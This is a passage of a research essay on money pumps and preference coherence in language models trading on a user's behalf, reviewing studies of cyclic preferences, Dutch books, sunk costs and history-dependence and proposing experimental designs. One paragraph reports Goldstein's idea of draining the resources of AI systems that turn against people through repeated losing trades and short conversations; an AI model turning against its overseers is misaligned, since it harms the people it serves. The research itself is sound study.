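Searching for a money pump inside one conversation is a much larger task than testing preferences. With ten tickets, a researcher has 45 pairs to compare in new chats. A trader who can offer any of the nine other tickets at each of six turns has 531,441 possible series of offers, or about 34 trillion if each offer can be worded in 20 ways. A researcher could find a series that works without trying them all, but a few hundred failed attempts are weak evidence that none exists.

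Dependence on the transcript can block a money pump, as it does under Thornley's rule, but it can also create one even when a model's answers in separate chats are consistent. Suppose that in new chats a model prefers A to B, always refuses to swap A for B, and will pay a dollar to swap B for A. These preferences contain no cycle. But if the model is asked to swap A for B three times in one chat, it refuses twice and then accepts. A trader can therefore ask three times, get A in exchange for B, and sell A back for a dollar. The user started with A and 100 dollars and ends with A and 99 dollars.

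The model's mistake was giving in to the third request. Buying A back was sensible. If A is worth 50 dollars to the user and B is worth 40, refusing to buy A back because the model once had it for free would cost the user another nine dollars. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs is convincing here, since what the user can still gain depends only on future trades. Thornley's rule would not help. It would forbid the model to choose either A⁻ or B, because the user prefers A to both. If the trader can repeat the routine, a model that always gives in and buys back loses a dollar each time.

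A model that buys and sells for a user deals with people who profit from its mistakes and can try one series of offers after another. That is a reason to take money pumps seriously despite an objection from MichaelStJules, who asks in a comment on Thornley's post who would money-pump a superintelligence, and says that many pumps seem contrived and unlikely to arise without an adversary.

Describing the model's state differently doesn't restore the user's dollar. Someone could say that the model preferred "A and 99 dollars after a friendly series of trades" to A and 100 dollars without the trades. On that description, the model got what it preferred, so there was no money pump in the strict sense. But the model was acting for the user, its principal, and if the user wanted only tickets and money, the trades left the user a dollar worse off.

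The account therefore has to reflect what the principal cares about. If the user valued the trader's goodwill at five dollars and the trades secured it, the trades were worth making. A loss in the account also doesn't prove that the model's preferences are inconsistent. The person who sold an umbrella and bought it back had consistent preferences and still lost two dollars.

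## Money pumps across separate or shortened contexts

If the model trades for the user in many chats, a trader can make each of the three ticket offers in a new one. No earlier swap then appears in the transcript, so the model answers each offer as it would if that offer came alone. This avoids the problem in the long chat, where the model's preferences didn't stay stable from one offer to the next. Goldstein's argument that language models are vulnerable to money pumps is mainly about cases like this.

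### Three majorities that form a cycle

Goldstein imagines asking a model to choose between two of three options at a time. It answers as though it were unsure how it ranks them, with these probabilities:

- A over B over C: 0.4
- B over C over A: 0.2
- C over A over B: 0.2
- C over B over A: 0.2

The probability that the model chooses A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. These are the first and third, so the probability is 0.6. The first and second rankings put B above C, and the last three put C above A, so the probabilities of choosing B over C and C over A are also 0.6. If the system always takes the most likely answer, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

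Each of the four rankings is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we add them up. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that the same thing can happen in an election. One majority of voters can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though no voter has cyclic preferences.

A trader can now run the standard money pump with each offer in its own chat and a small fee for every swap. The model accepts all three offers, and the user ends up with A again, having paid three fees.

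If the model samples its answers independently, it accepts each offer with probability 0.6 and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. But a new chat doesn't include earlier refusals, so the trader can repeat a refused offer there. With up to three chats for each swap, the trader completes the loop about 82 per cent of the time.

When the model's choices are sampled, the trader doesn't need a cycle in the model's preferences. The model pays for A rather than B in 60 per cent of chats and for B rather than A in 40 per cent, so the trader can sell it the two tickets alternately and collect two fees in a little over four chats on average. Goldstein therefore says that a sampling model is open to money pumps whenever it gives some probability to each of two different rankings.

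### Do models meet the assumptions?

The argument assumes that the model has what Goldstein calls semantic coherence, which means that its answer probabilities for different questions fit together according to what the questions mean. In the example, a single distribution over rankings determines the answers to all three questions. The argument also assumes that the model is uncertain enough to spread its probability over several rankings.

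These two assumptions don't guarantee a cycle for a model that gives the most likely answer. Suppose the ranking A over B over C has probability 0.4, A over C over B has 0.3, and B over A over C has 0.3. No ranking has more than half the probability, but the model still chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, which is consistent. Whether a cycle appears depends on which rankings have nonzero probability, not just on how many do.

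Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models for cyclic preferences. In each separate prompt, a model chose between two investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk, and answered with a single token. The models' choices were transitive in all or nearly all cases.

We would expect this if a model were uncertain only about how risk-averse to be. If one of two portfolios has both a higher return and a higher risk, the safer one is better above some level of risk aversion. The most likely answer is then the one that an agent with the median level of risk aversion would give. That agent ranks portfolios consistently, so the most likely answers can't form a cycle, however uncertain the model is.

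Choices about jokes or moral dilemmas are harder to reduce to one number. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a test in which seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In nearly all cases, a single ranking with random noise couldn't explain the pattern of choices. When the models had to pick which of two people a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

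A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, which is close to Goldstein's picture. But for Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, while the jokes needed about three. Chawla and colleagues don't claim that a model actually draws a ranking before it answers.

A model can be exploitable across chats without being uncertain. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for whoever accepts them, whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar treated the models' probabilities as prices and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning.

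In one case, the probabilities were 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the adjacent range, and 0.8167 for the two combined. At prices matching these probabilities, a bet that pays one dollar on each of the two narrow ranges costs about 78 cents in total, and the same bet on the combined range sells for about 82 cents. Someone who buys the first two bets and sells the third keeps just over three cents whatever the stock does, because the payouts cancel.

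For GPT-OSS-120B, 95 per cent of the answers were the same in all five attempts, so uncertainty of the kind Goldstein describes can't explain much of its incoherence. Its answers to related questions just don't fit together, which means that it violates his other assumption, semantic coherence. The size of the problem varies a great deal. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 per cent of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. (Nobody traded on these forecasts, so the profits only measure incoherence.)

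I think Goldstein is right that separate chats leave models exploitable, but he overstates the case in saying that their architecture guarantees cycles. Training can also change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained one open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched that attitude.

### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

Goldstein argues against the existence of what he calls an agent of the model, which would have the same beliefs and desires in every chat. An agent of the context, by contrast, exists only within one conversation, and the model's first answers there may determine what it wants. He concedes that this second kind of agent could in principle be coherent, because each new prompt contains the earlier answers.

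His own numbers show how this could work. Suppose the model treats its earlier answers as evidence of its ranking. It holds A and pays to swap it for C with probability 0.6. If it does, only the three rankings with C above A remain possible, and they are equally likely. One of them puts B above C, so the model pays to swap C for B with probability 1/3. If it makes that swap too, the only ranking left is B over C over A. The model will then not pay to swap B for A, so the probability of all three trades is 0, compared with 0.216 in separate chats.

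The order of the questions affects the preferences of the agent defined by the context. A model that always gives its most likely answer settles on the ranking A over B over C if someone asks it to choose first between A and B, then between B and C. If the first choice is between A and C, it chooses C, which rules out that ranking.

This shows only that a model can be coherent within a conversation. Some evidence suggests that putting related questions together helps. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 of a stock's next-day probabilities in one request, its incoherence almost disappeared. But a model can still contradict itself as a conversation goes on.

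*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a model whose current probability for an event differs from the average probability it predicts it will give after the next piece of news. A trader can exploit the difference with bets that are fair by the model's probabilities at the time. If the difference is D, the trader can guarantee taking up to D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, so a gap of ten percentage points could cost the model about 9 per cent.

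Goldstein compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser with cyclic preferences, who chooses A over B and B over C, then sticks with A over C despite otherwise preferring C. He leaves open whether such a model has coherent preferences that its earlier choices created, or incoherent ones that those choices override. In either case, the trader can't complete the loop in that conversation.

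However, a resolute person still remembers their choices the next day. A model's earlier choices can keep it consistent with a ranking only while they are in its transcript, so a trader can remove that constraint by opening a new chat.

### One account, several conversations

Suppose the user has a ticket to A and 100 dollars, and lets the model trade from this account in any chat. A trader opens three chats and makes one offer in each, charging a dollar per swap. The model swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves the account with A and 97 dollars. No single transcript contains the loop, because each records only one swap, in which the model paid a dollar for a ticket it preferred.

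If we treat each conversation as a separate agent, none of the three agents has been money-pumped, because each made one trade it preferred and never saw another offer. This also isn't a money pump in the strict sense, because none of them knew the whole series of offers in advance. But the model owns no money, so the user lost the three dollars. The policy is therefore exploitable, even though each choice looks reasonable within its own conversation.

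Now suppose the chats belong to three users with separate accounts. One pays to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and the third to swap B for A. The model's replies and the trader's income are the same as before, but nobody has paid to end up with the ticket they started with. If each user agrees with the model's choice, none of them has a complaint. Whether the model's replies form a losing series therefore depends on who pays for each swap as well as on what the transcripts contain.

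A similar problem arises when a model plays several roles. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends testing coherence within one role at a time, since it isn't clear that a model should give consistent answers in different roles. That seems a fair way to judge whether the model is rational. But a user who has it act as a ticket buyer in one chat and a financial adviser in another, both for the same account, can still lose money when their answers conflict.

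Goldstein sees a possible benefit in this weakness. If AI systems turned against people, we might be able to drain their resources by offering them one losing trade after another, so he suggests that keeping conversations short could make models safer. But short conversations would also expose a loyal assistant to dishonest traders. The method would also be much less reliable against a system that added a record of its past trades to every new transcript.

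### When the same text comes back

Shortening the record within a single conversation can have the same effect as starting a new one. Jaffray defines the victim of a money pump as someone who pays a fee and returns to a decision situation they have already faced. Paying is a mistake because they could have refused, kept the fee, and had the same opportunities.

If the software never truncates a chat, the transcript grows with every message, so the model never receives the same text twice. The model may hold the same ticket and face the same offer again, but the transcript now includes the earlier exchange. A text can recur only after the context window fills and the oldest tokens drop out, as in the Markov chain that Zekri and colleagues describe. A trader can then make a text recur by sending the same messages again.

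Suppose the software gives the model only the last offer, its reply, and the new offer. Each swap costs a dollar, and the messages don't include the user's remaining balance. The user starts with A and 100 dollars.

| Offer | What the text contains | Account after accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New offer: A for C | C and 99 dollars |
| 2 | Accepted A for C. New offer: C for B | B and 98 dollars |
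| 3 | Accepted C for B. New offer: B for A | A and 97 dollars |
| 4 | Accepted B for A. New offer: A for C | C and 96 dollars |
| 5 | Accepted A for C. New offer: C for B | B and 95 dollars |
| 6 | Accepted C for B. New offer: B for A | A and 94 dollars |

The text at the fifth offer is identical to the text at the second, and the sixth matches the third. If the model's policy is deterministic, so that the same text always gets the same reply, a model that has accepted the first four offers will accept every later one. The account loses three dollars on each loop until it is empty. The model would go on accepting even then, because the text contains no sign that the money has run out.

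If each message stated the balance, the texts would differ, and the model could accept at 98 dollars and refuse at 95. It might still pay every time, but repeated text would no longer guarantee that. The text in a window that held 30 offers would eventually repeat too, but by then it would include about ten trips round the loop. The trader would therefore need a model that keeps paying even with that record in its context.

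Random sampling makes the loss less certain. If the model accepts each offer with probability 0.9 and the trader stops at the first refusal, the trader collects nine dollars on average. The model is no more likely to refuse on the tenth loop than on the second, because it receives the same text both times.

### Records that are false or incomplete

Software that replaces old messages with a summary can cause losses even without a loop of trades. Suppose the user already has a ticket to A, but the summary leaves this out. A seller offers A for 50 dollars, and the model buys a second ticket that the user can't use. Or suppose the user said she would pay up to 40 dollars for B, but the summary says 80, so the model pays 70. In both cases the summary changed the model's decision state but not what the user owned or wanted.

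These losses don't show that the model's preferences are inconsistent, because it lacked information, like the person who sold an umbrella before the rain. But a person who reads a false note about a conversation may remember what was actually said, while a model has to rely on the text unless it can look up the account or ask the user.

A false record can also protect the account. If the summary falsely lists the two earlier ticket swaps, the model may decline to pay for A as often as it does at the end of the long chat. Researchers rely on the same effect when they write a history for a model to see how it responds.

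True but irrelevant text can change a model's choices. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added a note to their questions saying that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. A trader who can add such a remark to the transcript may therefore be able to shift the price at which the model will trade.

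## Experiments that separate history-dependence from inconsistency

If a remark about coffee can change a model's answers, a difference between its acceptance rates in a long chat and a new one may have little to do with the trades in the long chat. Even if the trades do cause the difference, we can't tell from it whether the model departed from a plan. Economists face the same two problems with people, and they test separability with one kind of experiment and dynamic consistency with another.

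### Do people let bygones be bygones?

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer's *Are bygones bygones?* (2010) tested separability with a game much like the one with the random draw and the 3,000 dollars. Volunteers at the University of Nottingham, mostly students, chose between £8 for sure and an 80 per cent chance of £14. One group made this choice straight away. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares, knowing that six were losing squares. Anyone who hit a losing square got nothing and never reached the choice. In a third group, only one of the eight squares was a losing one, but people had to pick six. The second and third groups had the same 25 per cent chance of reaching the choice but faced different numbers of risks.

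If people choose as Machina describes, they should gamble more often after getting through the earlier risk, and equally often in both groups with squares. They should gamble less often if they feel lucky and don't want to push their luck, especially after six lucky picks.

Of the 377 people who took part, 144 reached the choice. The share who gambled was 56 per cent with no history, 48 per cent after one pick and 52 per cent after six. If history had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 70 per cent of the time, so the experiment gives no reason to reject separability. Only four of the 144 mentioned the past when asked to explain their choices.

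The result would mean little if these people maximised expected utility, because Machina's argument would then predict no difference, but their answers to a questionnaire suggest that many didn't. About 54 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of £30 to a sure £18, while 88 per cent preferred a 15 per cent chance of £30 to a 20 per cent chance of £18. If everyone had followed Machina's procedure, the share gambling after the squares should have been well above half. The experiment is less informative about smaller effects, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the two groups combined runs from an 11-point rise in gambling to a 23-point fall.

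Each person made only one choice for real money. Paying people for one of several choices, picked at random, would have turned the whole session into a larger decision tree. The experimenters would then have had to assume separability, which they were trying to test, to treat each choice in isolation.

Nobody asked the participants for a plan before they picked their squares, so the experiment doesn't test dynamic consistency. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) had earlier tested four principles of choice over time, including separability, in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. Only timing independence failed. This principle roughly requires people to choose the same way whether they commit before a chance event or decide after it.

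### Planned and actual gambling

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared plans with later choices. They recruited people online, gave each of them 13 dollars, and let them bet 50 cents on each of up to 26 fair tosses, stopping whenever they liked. One group of 99 decided toss by toss, while another 99 first set a total gain and a total loss at which their betting would stop automatically. These limits were binding, so people had a reason to state the plan they actually preferred.

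Among the planners who started betting, 84 per cent set a smaller loss limit than gain limit. The average loss limit was $4.20 and the average gain limit was $7.99. They planned to stop fairly early if they lost and to carry on if they won. People who decided toss by toss did the opposite. Under the plans, the chance of betting beyond the third round was 12 percentage points higher after winning the first toss than after losing it. Among people who decided toss by toss, it was 27 points lower. This 39-point gap narrowed later and was no longer statistically significant in the last ten rounds.

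Using separate groups kept planning from influencing the toss-by-toss choices, but the kinds of people who started betting could differ between the groups. 94 planners started, compared with 81 of the others. To check whether this mattered, Heimer and colleagues randomly dropped planners with the common kind of plan until the numbers matched, and the difference remained.

I'm less sure how much of the gap comes from the form of the question. The planners set limits, while the others answered a yes-or-no question after each toss. In a further study, Heimer and colleagues asked 160 people, after the first toss, for the most they were willing to win or lose in total. The answers resembled the plans, with gain limits more than twice the loss limits whether the person had just won or lost. Heimer and colleagues take this as support for treating the plans as what people really want. But it also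 shows that changing the question can largely remove the reversal, even when the remaining bets are the same.

They found a similar reversal in the records of 187,521 traders at an online broker, which required a gain limit and a loss limit for every position but let traders revise them. After adjusting for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was larger than the gain limit by 5.5 points. Some traders may have been responding to news, although half of the positions lasted less than four hours. The laboratory result is better evidence of dynamic inconsistency because everyone knew the odds and could learn nothing about later tosses from earlier ones.

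None of this tests separability, which would require a group that started with a loser's balance and the same number of tosses left but had lost nothing. A third group of 97 could bet on a single toss, and fewer of them did, but they also had fewer bets ahead of them.

### Five arms for a language model

A researcher can combine the two designs for a language model. Suppose a model manages 200 dollars for a user, who says that there will be two tosses of a fair coin. Each bet wins 120 dollars on heads and loses 100 on tails. The first bet is compulsory, and the model may accept or decline the second. The researcher wants to know how often it accepts after losing the first. She uses five arms, or versions of the experiment, and runs each many times in new chats:

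1. **Choice alone.** The model has 100 dollars and receives one offer of the bet.
2. **Plan in advance.** The model has 200 dollars. Before the first toss, it says whether it will take the second bet if the first one loses. The chat ends there.
3. **History played out.** The model loses the first bet and then decides about the second. Nobody asks it for a plan.
4. **History with the plan.** The model answers the planning question, loses the first bet and then decides, with its plan still in the transcript.
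5. **Summary.** The model decides after reading a short, neutral note, which says that the account began with 200 dollars, the first bet lost 100 and one bet remains.

Comparing arms 1 and 3 tests separability, because the balance and the bet are the same in both. Comparing arms 2 and 3 tests dynamic consistency. A difference between arms 3 and 4 shows that the written plan itself changes the model's decision state. If arms 3 and 5 differ, something in the full exchange other than the facts in the summary affects the choice.

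The model must give a plan it would want to be bound by, but in arm 4 it must remain free to break that plan. Heimer and colleagues solved this problem in another study by asking people for limits before telling them whether the limits would be binding. Of those who later reached a non-binding limit, 81 per cent kept betting. The researcher can use the same wording in arms 2 and 4, then tell the model in arm 4, after the toss, that its answer isn't binding.

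The planning question needs its own branch because a model that has written down a plan is in a different state when it chooses. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models changed their answers about half as often when they could see their first answer. *Plan Revisions in Dynamic Portfolio Choice* (De Giorgi, Omar and Post, 2026) describes a study in which people make a complete investment plan and may revise it after each return, which corresponds to arm 4. An experimenter can't make a person forget having planned, but with a model she can go back to the transcript from before the planning question and continue from there.

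As with the secret choices that Shkolnikov studied, the answers in arm 2 show only what the model in arm 3 would have planned if someone had asked. They don't show that it had an unstated plan.

Arm 4 has an advantage over the same experiment on people. People who plan to stop may be more cautious than people who plan to continue, so their later choices may differ because of their characters. In arm 4, every run has the same transcript until the model writes its plan, and random sampling produces the different plans. If runs with "I'll stop" later accept less often than runs with "I'll continue", what the model wrote must have caused the difference. If the model also wrote out its reasoning and that stays in the transcript, the reasoning may also contribute to the effect.

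### What else could cause a difference

Arm 3 has a longer transcript than arm 1, and length alone can affect a model. *Think or Remember* (2026) reports that a small model solved 17 of 96 new tasks when it carried over the history of earlier tasks, and 30 when it started fresh. The researcher therefore needs a second version of arm 1 with earlier turns that match those in arm 3. In this version, the model starts with 100 dollars, the user tosses the coin with nothing at stake, it lands tails, and the user then offers the bet. This transcript can have the same number of messages as arm 3, most of the same words, and the final offer in the same position.

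Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a control of this kind to study whether agents stick with a failing search. They compared a history of failed searches with no history and with a neutral history of the same shape and length. Their method splits the total effect in two. If p₃ is the acceptance rate in arm 3, p₁ the rate for the short version of arm 1 and pₘ the rate for the matched version, then

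p₃ − p₁ = (p₃ − pₘ) + (pₘ − p₁).

The first difference on the right is the effect of having lost money, and the second is the effect of the extra conversation.

The matched version also controls for what the history reveals about the coin. If a model isn't certain that the coin is fair, seeing tails is a reason to expect tails again. For example, if it starts with equal probability on every possible bias, one tails lowers its probability of heads on the next toss from one half to one third. The bet then loses about $27 on average, whereas with a fair coin it gains $10. A model that declines after losing the first bet may be making this inference, but it would make the same inference in the matched version, where the coin also landed tails.

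Models may also repeat what they did before. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a term that favours the previous action, separate from how much the model values each option. The first bet is compulsory partly so that the transcript contains no earlier "I accept" for the model to repeat. The paper also allows for random lapses. If a model ignores the offer and answers at random in a tenth of runs, a true gap of 40 points will appear as 36.

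The planning question should use nearly the same words as the final offer, given what happened when Heimer and colleagues changed theirs. But the planning question includes "if I offer you this bet" and the final offer includes "I am offering you this bet", and a model might respond differently to the two wordings for reasons unrelated to the loss. The researcher can check for this by asking both questions about a bet with no earlier toss.

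She could save time by writing the earlier turns herself, including the lost toss, since the model would receive the same text either way. But this doesn't work with every model. Xiao and Yu had to leave Claude Fable 5 out of their tests of failed searches because its safety layer blocked the invented tool histories. They also tested whether it mattered if the same earlier work was described as the agent's own or as someone else's. That comparison would be a useful addition here if the first bet were voluntary.

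Random sampling alone can make a model's plan disagree with its later choice, so researchers have to compare acceptance rates between arms rather than single replies. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines consistency differently, as similar behaviour across repeated runs with identical context. A model that accepts half the time in every arm is highly variable across runs, but comparing the arms shows no violation of separability or dynamic consistency.

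Running one transcript a thousand times gives a precise acceptance rate for that transcript only. The researcher should also vary the names, amounts and wording, and compare the arms within each variation. If the results are only averaged across all variations, a history that raises acceptance in half of them and lowers it in the other half could appear to have no effect.

### Reading the results

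The acceptance rates below are invented. Suppose each comes from 1,000 runs, so a difference of up to about four points between two rates could easily be due to chance.

| Arm | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice alone, short chat | 31% | 62% | 20% |
| 1. Choice alone, matched earlier turns | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 2. Plan in advance | 60% | 25% | 28% |
| 3. History played out | 61% | 59% | 62% |
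| 4. History with the plan | 59% | 30% | 35% |
| 5. Summary | 60% | 61% | 33% |

Model 1 accepts twice as often after losing as in the matched chat, so it violates separability. But its choices match its plans. The summary has the same effect as the full exchange, so the loss itself seems to matter more than how the conversation went.

Model 2 makes much the same choices with or without the loss, but it accepts far more often than it planned, so it is separable and dynamically inconsistent. Its acceptance rate falls from 59 to 30 per cent when its plan stays in the transcript, as in arm 4. A researcher who ran only that arm would compare 30 per cent with the planned 25 and conclude that the model nearly keeps its plans, without seeing that it does so mainly when they are in the transcript.

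Model 3 fails both tests. Its rate is 42 points higher after the loss than in the short chat. The extra conversation adds 10 points, and losing money in it adds the other 32. With the summary, which also includes the loss, the rate is only 33 per cent, so something in the full exchange, perhaps the user's sympathetic message after the toss, must account for most of the effect.

### Testing for exploitability

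These rates don't show that a trader can take money from the model. The second bet gains 10 dollars on average, so Model 3 earns more for the user by breaking its plan. In the experiment by Heimer and colleagues, every strategy had the same expected earnings because all the tosses were fair.

To test exploitability, the researcher has to make real offers one after another. Software should carry out each swap the model accepts, and the next offer should depend on the model's reply. The researcher should also describe the whole series before the first offer, so that missing information can't explain a loss, as it can in the umbrella example. An undisclosed version is worth running too, because an actual trader wouldn't be so open, but a loss there wouldn't be a money pump in the strict sense.

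Finally, the experimenter has to record the tickets and money at the end of every conversation, including those that stop early, and value them at prices the user set beforehand. Suppose the user values A at 50 dollars, C at 45 and B at 40. With the series disclosed, the model swaps A for C in 90 per cent of runs, then C for B in 90 per cent of those, and then pays a dollar to get A back in 20 per cent of the runs that remain. The trader completes the pump in only 16 per cent of conversations, each costing the user a dollar. In 65 per cent, the model refuses the last offer and leaves the user with B, a loss of 10 dollars. The average loss is about 7 dollars per conversation, and nearly all of it comes from runs that would be recorded as successes for the model if the experimenter counted only completed money pumps.

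## What experiments on language models show

Xiao and Yu tested whether a record of failed searches makes a model less likely to try a different line of inquiry. Suppose a model is looking for an answer in a collection of documents, and its first ten searches have followed an unproductive line of inquiry, although it can still search for anything.

### Staying with a failed search

This test used 200 small, generated fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents. In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. One trail of documents leads from the curator's delegation to Dagny Hollman, who led it, and then to Cobalt Laboratories, which she founded. Another leads from the organising committee to Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

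Each model could take 12 actions, which were either searching by keyword or opening a document. Before the first action, the experimenters inserted ten searches and their results into the transcript, written as if the model had made the searches itself. In one version, the inserted searches followed the false trail. In a neutral version, they returned unrelated documents, with the same number of turns and nearly the same amount of text. A model counted as switching if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

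All nine models that took part switched in every world when no searches were inserted. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which they switched after each kind of history.

| Model | Neutral history | Failed searches | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
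| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0 | 23.5 | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |

The length of the transcript can't explain these drops, because the neutral history was about as long and affected only Qwen3-Next. Failed searches also affected Qwen3-Next by far the most, and two of them were enough to cause a large drop in its switching.

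The remaining options were the same in every version, since the inserted searches didn't use up any of the 12 actions. But the histories contained different information. In the Norwick example, the first search on the false trail also lists the document about the curator's delegation, which belongs to the right trail. A model that notices this document can open it directly, which doesn't count as switching because the measure counts only searches. Some of the drop could come from models that left the false trail without needing another search. The neutral history doesn't control for this, because it never mentions a document from either trail.

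The prompt may also have encouraged models to stay on the false trail. After the ten inserted searches, which began with the organising committee, a message told the model to continue its investigation from where it had left off. The model could have taken this as a request for more searches of the same kind. Repeating the test with a prompt that asked only for the answer would show how much of the drop comes from following that instruction.

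The experiment is good evidence that the question, the documents and the remaining actions are not a sufficient state summary. It is weaker evidence against separability, because a separable agent can still use what the past reveals about its options or what the user wants.

In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu presented the failed searches as a page of notes and told the model either that the notes were its own work or that a previous assistant had written them. None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often it switched, and for eight of them Xiao and Yu could rule out a difference of more than five points. Qwen3-Next switched eight points less often when the work was someone else's. Attachment to its own work would produce the opposite effect, but the difference could have been due to chance. The content of the earlier searches therefore seems to matter much more than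 who did them.

They also let the models make the early searches themselves, but rigged the first five pages of results to favour the false trail. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs lasted long enough to include a search with unrigged results, and the model switched in 24 of them. This is compatible with its 23.5 per cent switch rate after inserted searches. The runs that lasted may have been those in which the model was already likely to keep searching, and they contained five rigged searches instead of ten failed ones.

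### Why other tests of sunk costs disagree

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found almost no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B. The model read short descriptions of failing projects, with or without a sentence about money already invested, and chose whether to continue. A sunk-cost effect would make it continue more often when the sentence was included. Bose ran 12 versions of this comparison, varying whether the project came from a textbook case, whether the prompt named the sunk-cost experiment, and what personality the model had to adopt. The sentence made no difference in nine versions and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in studies of people.

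This tests separability more directly than the search experiment does, because the project's prospects were the same with and without the sentence, and the past investment gave no further information about them. gpt-oss-120B passed the test, but the invented model that kept funding a failed project for a user who wanted only money would have failed it.

However, the test was easy because the descriptions said outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If a model abandons the project nearly every time without the extra sentence, a weak tendency to continue might not show up. Past spending would be more likely to change the choice if the two options were more evenly matched.

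The two studies also present the past differently. A sentence about an investment gives the model a fact to weigh, whereas ten inserted searches give it a pattern of actions to continue. Bose also asked the model directly whether to continue or give up, while nobody asked the searching models whether they wanted to change direction. A model could therefore dismiss a past cost when asked about it and still continue a failing approach when nobody asks. This would reconcile the results, but so would a difference between models, because gpt-oss-120B wasn't one of those that did the searches. Giving the same models both tasks would show which explanation is right.

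Perhaps gpt-oss-120B recognised the sunk-cost experiment and gave the approved answer. In another of Bose's tests, it had to say which lines were the same length after being told that several others had agreed on a wrong answer. It followed the others 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never otherwise. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no comparable effect, but a model trained on text about the sunk-cost fallacy may avoid it even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment.

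*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) found very little commitment to failing investments in some settings and a great deal in others. The researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to act as a financial executive and invest 10 million dollars in one of a company's two divisions. They then described five years of good or bad results and asked it to split another 20 million dollars between the divisions. In a second version, a predecessor had made the first investment.

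After bad results, o4-mini gave the original division an average of 4.65 million when it had picked that division itself and 5.18 million when the predecessor had. In the classic experiment on people, by contrast, those responsible for a bad investment put in the most. After good results, the model's corresponding averages were 14.41 and 14.19 million.

The large gap between good and bad results isn't a sunk-cost effect, because past results are a reasonable guide to future ones. The small gap after bad results is harder to interpret. The model chose the first division in one version and the experimenters assigned it at random in the other, so the two versions may differ in how often each division was the failing one. Also, only the model that had made the first investment was told that its job depended on sound judgment. And because every version included an earlier investment, we can't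 tell whether 4.65 million is more or less than the model would have given the same division without one.

In another part of the study, o4-mini gave 69 per cent of a 50-million-dollar budget to a failing division while playing an executive who had championed it for over two decades. The character also held stock options tied to the division and had a divorce and a child's college fees to worry about. The options gave him a reason to favour the division that was unrelated to his past support for it. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group for this part. To separate the causes, they could have kept the options and removed the two decades of support.

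In the same study, two copies of the model discussed where to invest after bad results. When the copies were equal partners, they kept backing the failing division in 249 of 251 runs. When one copy only advised the other, this happened in 115 of 249. Both groups had the same kind of history, so the comparison is between two ways of making the decision together. The figures also need checking. The paper reports average shares for one division of 46.2 and 99.2 per cent in two groups of almost equal size, which would make the overall average about 73 per cent, but it gives 48.7.

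The results were also odd when o4-mini only advised a human executive. It supported his plan to move money to the other division in 86 per cent of cases where the first division had done well, but in only 13 per cent where that division had done badly. A model guided by the divisions' prospects should do the opposite, so this part of the study is weak evidence until someone explains the pattern.

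### When past effort is still worth something

Some of the work a model has already done on a task brings it closer to completion, and that work is not a sunk cost. Someone three-quarters of the way through a useful job has good reason to finish it rather than start another of the same size, and a test of persistence has to allow for this.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a fishing game. In each of 300 rounds, the model sees how many crabs, octopuses and fish it can add to a net. The net holds one kind of animal at a time, and filling it earns a point. If the model switches to a different kind, it loses whatever is in the net.

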